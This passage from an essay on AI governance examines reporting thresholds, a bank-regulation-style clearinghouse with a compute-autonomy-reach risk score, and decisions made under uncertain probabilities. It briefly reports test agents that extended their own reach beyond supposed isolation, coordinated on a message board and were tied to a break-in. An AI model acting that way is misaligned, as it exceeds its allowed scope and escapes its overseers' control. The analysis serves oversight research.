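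Reports of coordination would also need to include records that Moltbook's public posts lack, such as what each agent had read before it acted. Estimating a rate also requires the total number of agents, because ten incidents among a thousand agents would call for a very different response from ten among a million. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched in July.

Legal thresholds could exclude most of the relevant harm. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If 10,000 people each wrongly lost $500 in benefits, the total would be $5 million, well below that threshold. A reporting scheme that covered only catastrophes would collect no data on such cases, although they may be the most common kind of harm from networked agents and therefore the easiest to count.

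### An early-warning scheme modelled on bank regulation

Bank regulators faced a similar problem before 2008, when they examined banks one at a time and missed the risks that many banks shared. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting the post-2008 reforms to AI systems that developers use internally. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of lost control, and pass them to specialist groups with plans already prepared. Developers would also have to take more precautions with riskier systems, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans.

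One of the scheme's measures of risk multiplies three numbers: the computing power used to train the model, its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵

That is below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the upper end of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the developer faces the strictest controls because it withheld information.

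The measure would probably have worked badly in July. OpenAI believed that its test agents were isolated, so an assessor would have given them a very low reach. With a reach of 0.01 and an autonomy of 0.85, Mehta's example model would score about 2.6 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the threshold. Mehta partly addresses this problem by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models and requiring a new score whenever a model's reach changes. But the July agents extended their own reach within days, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. The formula also has no term for the number of running copies or whether they can communicate, so one agent and 1,200 agents on a message board would get the same score.

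The clearinghouse is the more promising half. Mehta wants it to look for patterns across companies, for example when the same trick for getting past a model's safeguards works at two or more developers within one reporting period. This would measure correlated behaviour directly, which no single company can do. The clearinghouse might also have connected OpenAI's message board with reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. Like CISA's playbook, though, it would help only if staff recognised an event as worth reporting. Mehta proposes exercises to measure how quickly reports reach the right people. Organisers could also plant an improvised message board to test whether staff report it at all.

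Mehta acknowledges the scheme's limits. It has no results yet, and the American agencies that would run it have no power to demand reports. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but no equivalent record exists for AI capability. The three numbers are estimates, and multiplying them could give false assurance. The scheme also covers developers' internal systems but not the hospitals, banks and agencies that buy their products. It could reveal that two models share a weakness, but it could not reveal that a benefits office and a bank had each connected one of them to the same claimant.

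### Deciding with a wide range

Some decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose a failure that depends on six conditions would cost the organisations involved £2 million, and the event tree gives its annual probability. A safeguard that reliably prevents the failure and costs £20,000 a year is worth buying if that probability is above 1%. The event tree's results, which range from 2% to 53%, are all above 1%, so analysts who disagree about each step can still agree on the safeguard.

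At £400,000 a year, the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is above 20%. An analyst who treats the six steps as independent and gives each a probability of 0.7 will get 12% and reject the safeguard. One who allows for a hidden common condition will get 27% and approve it. Debating whether each step should be 0.7 or 0.75 won't change the first analyst's decision, because six independent steps at 0.75 still give only 18%. It would be more useful to ask each organisation which model its system runs on and who supplies it.
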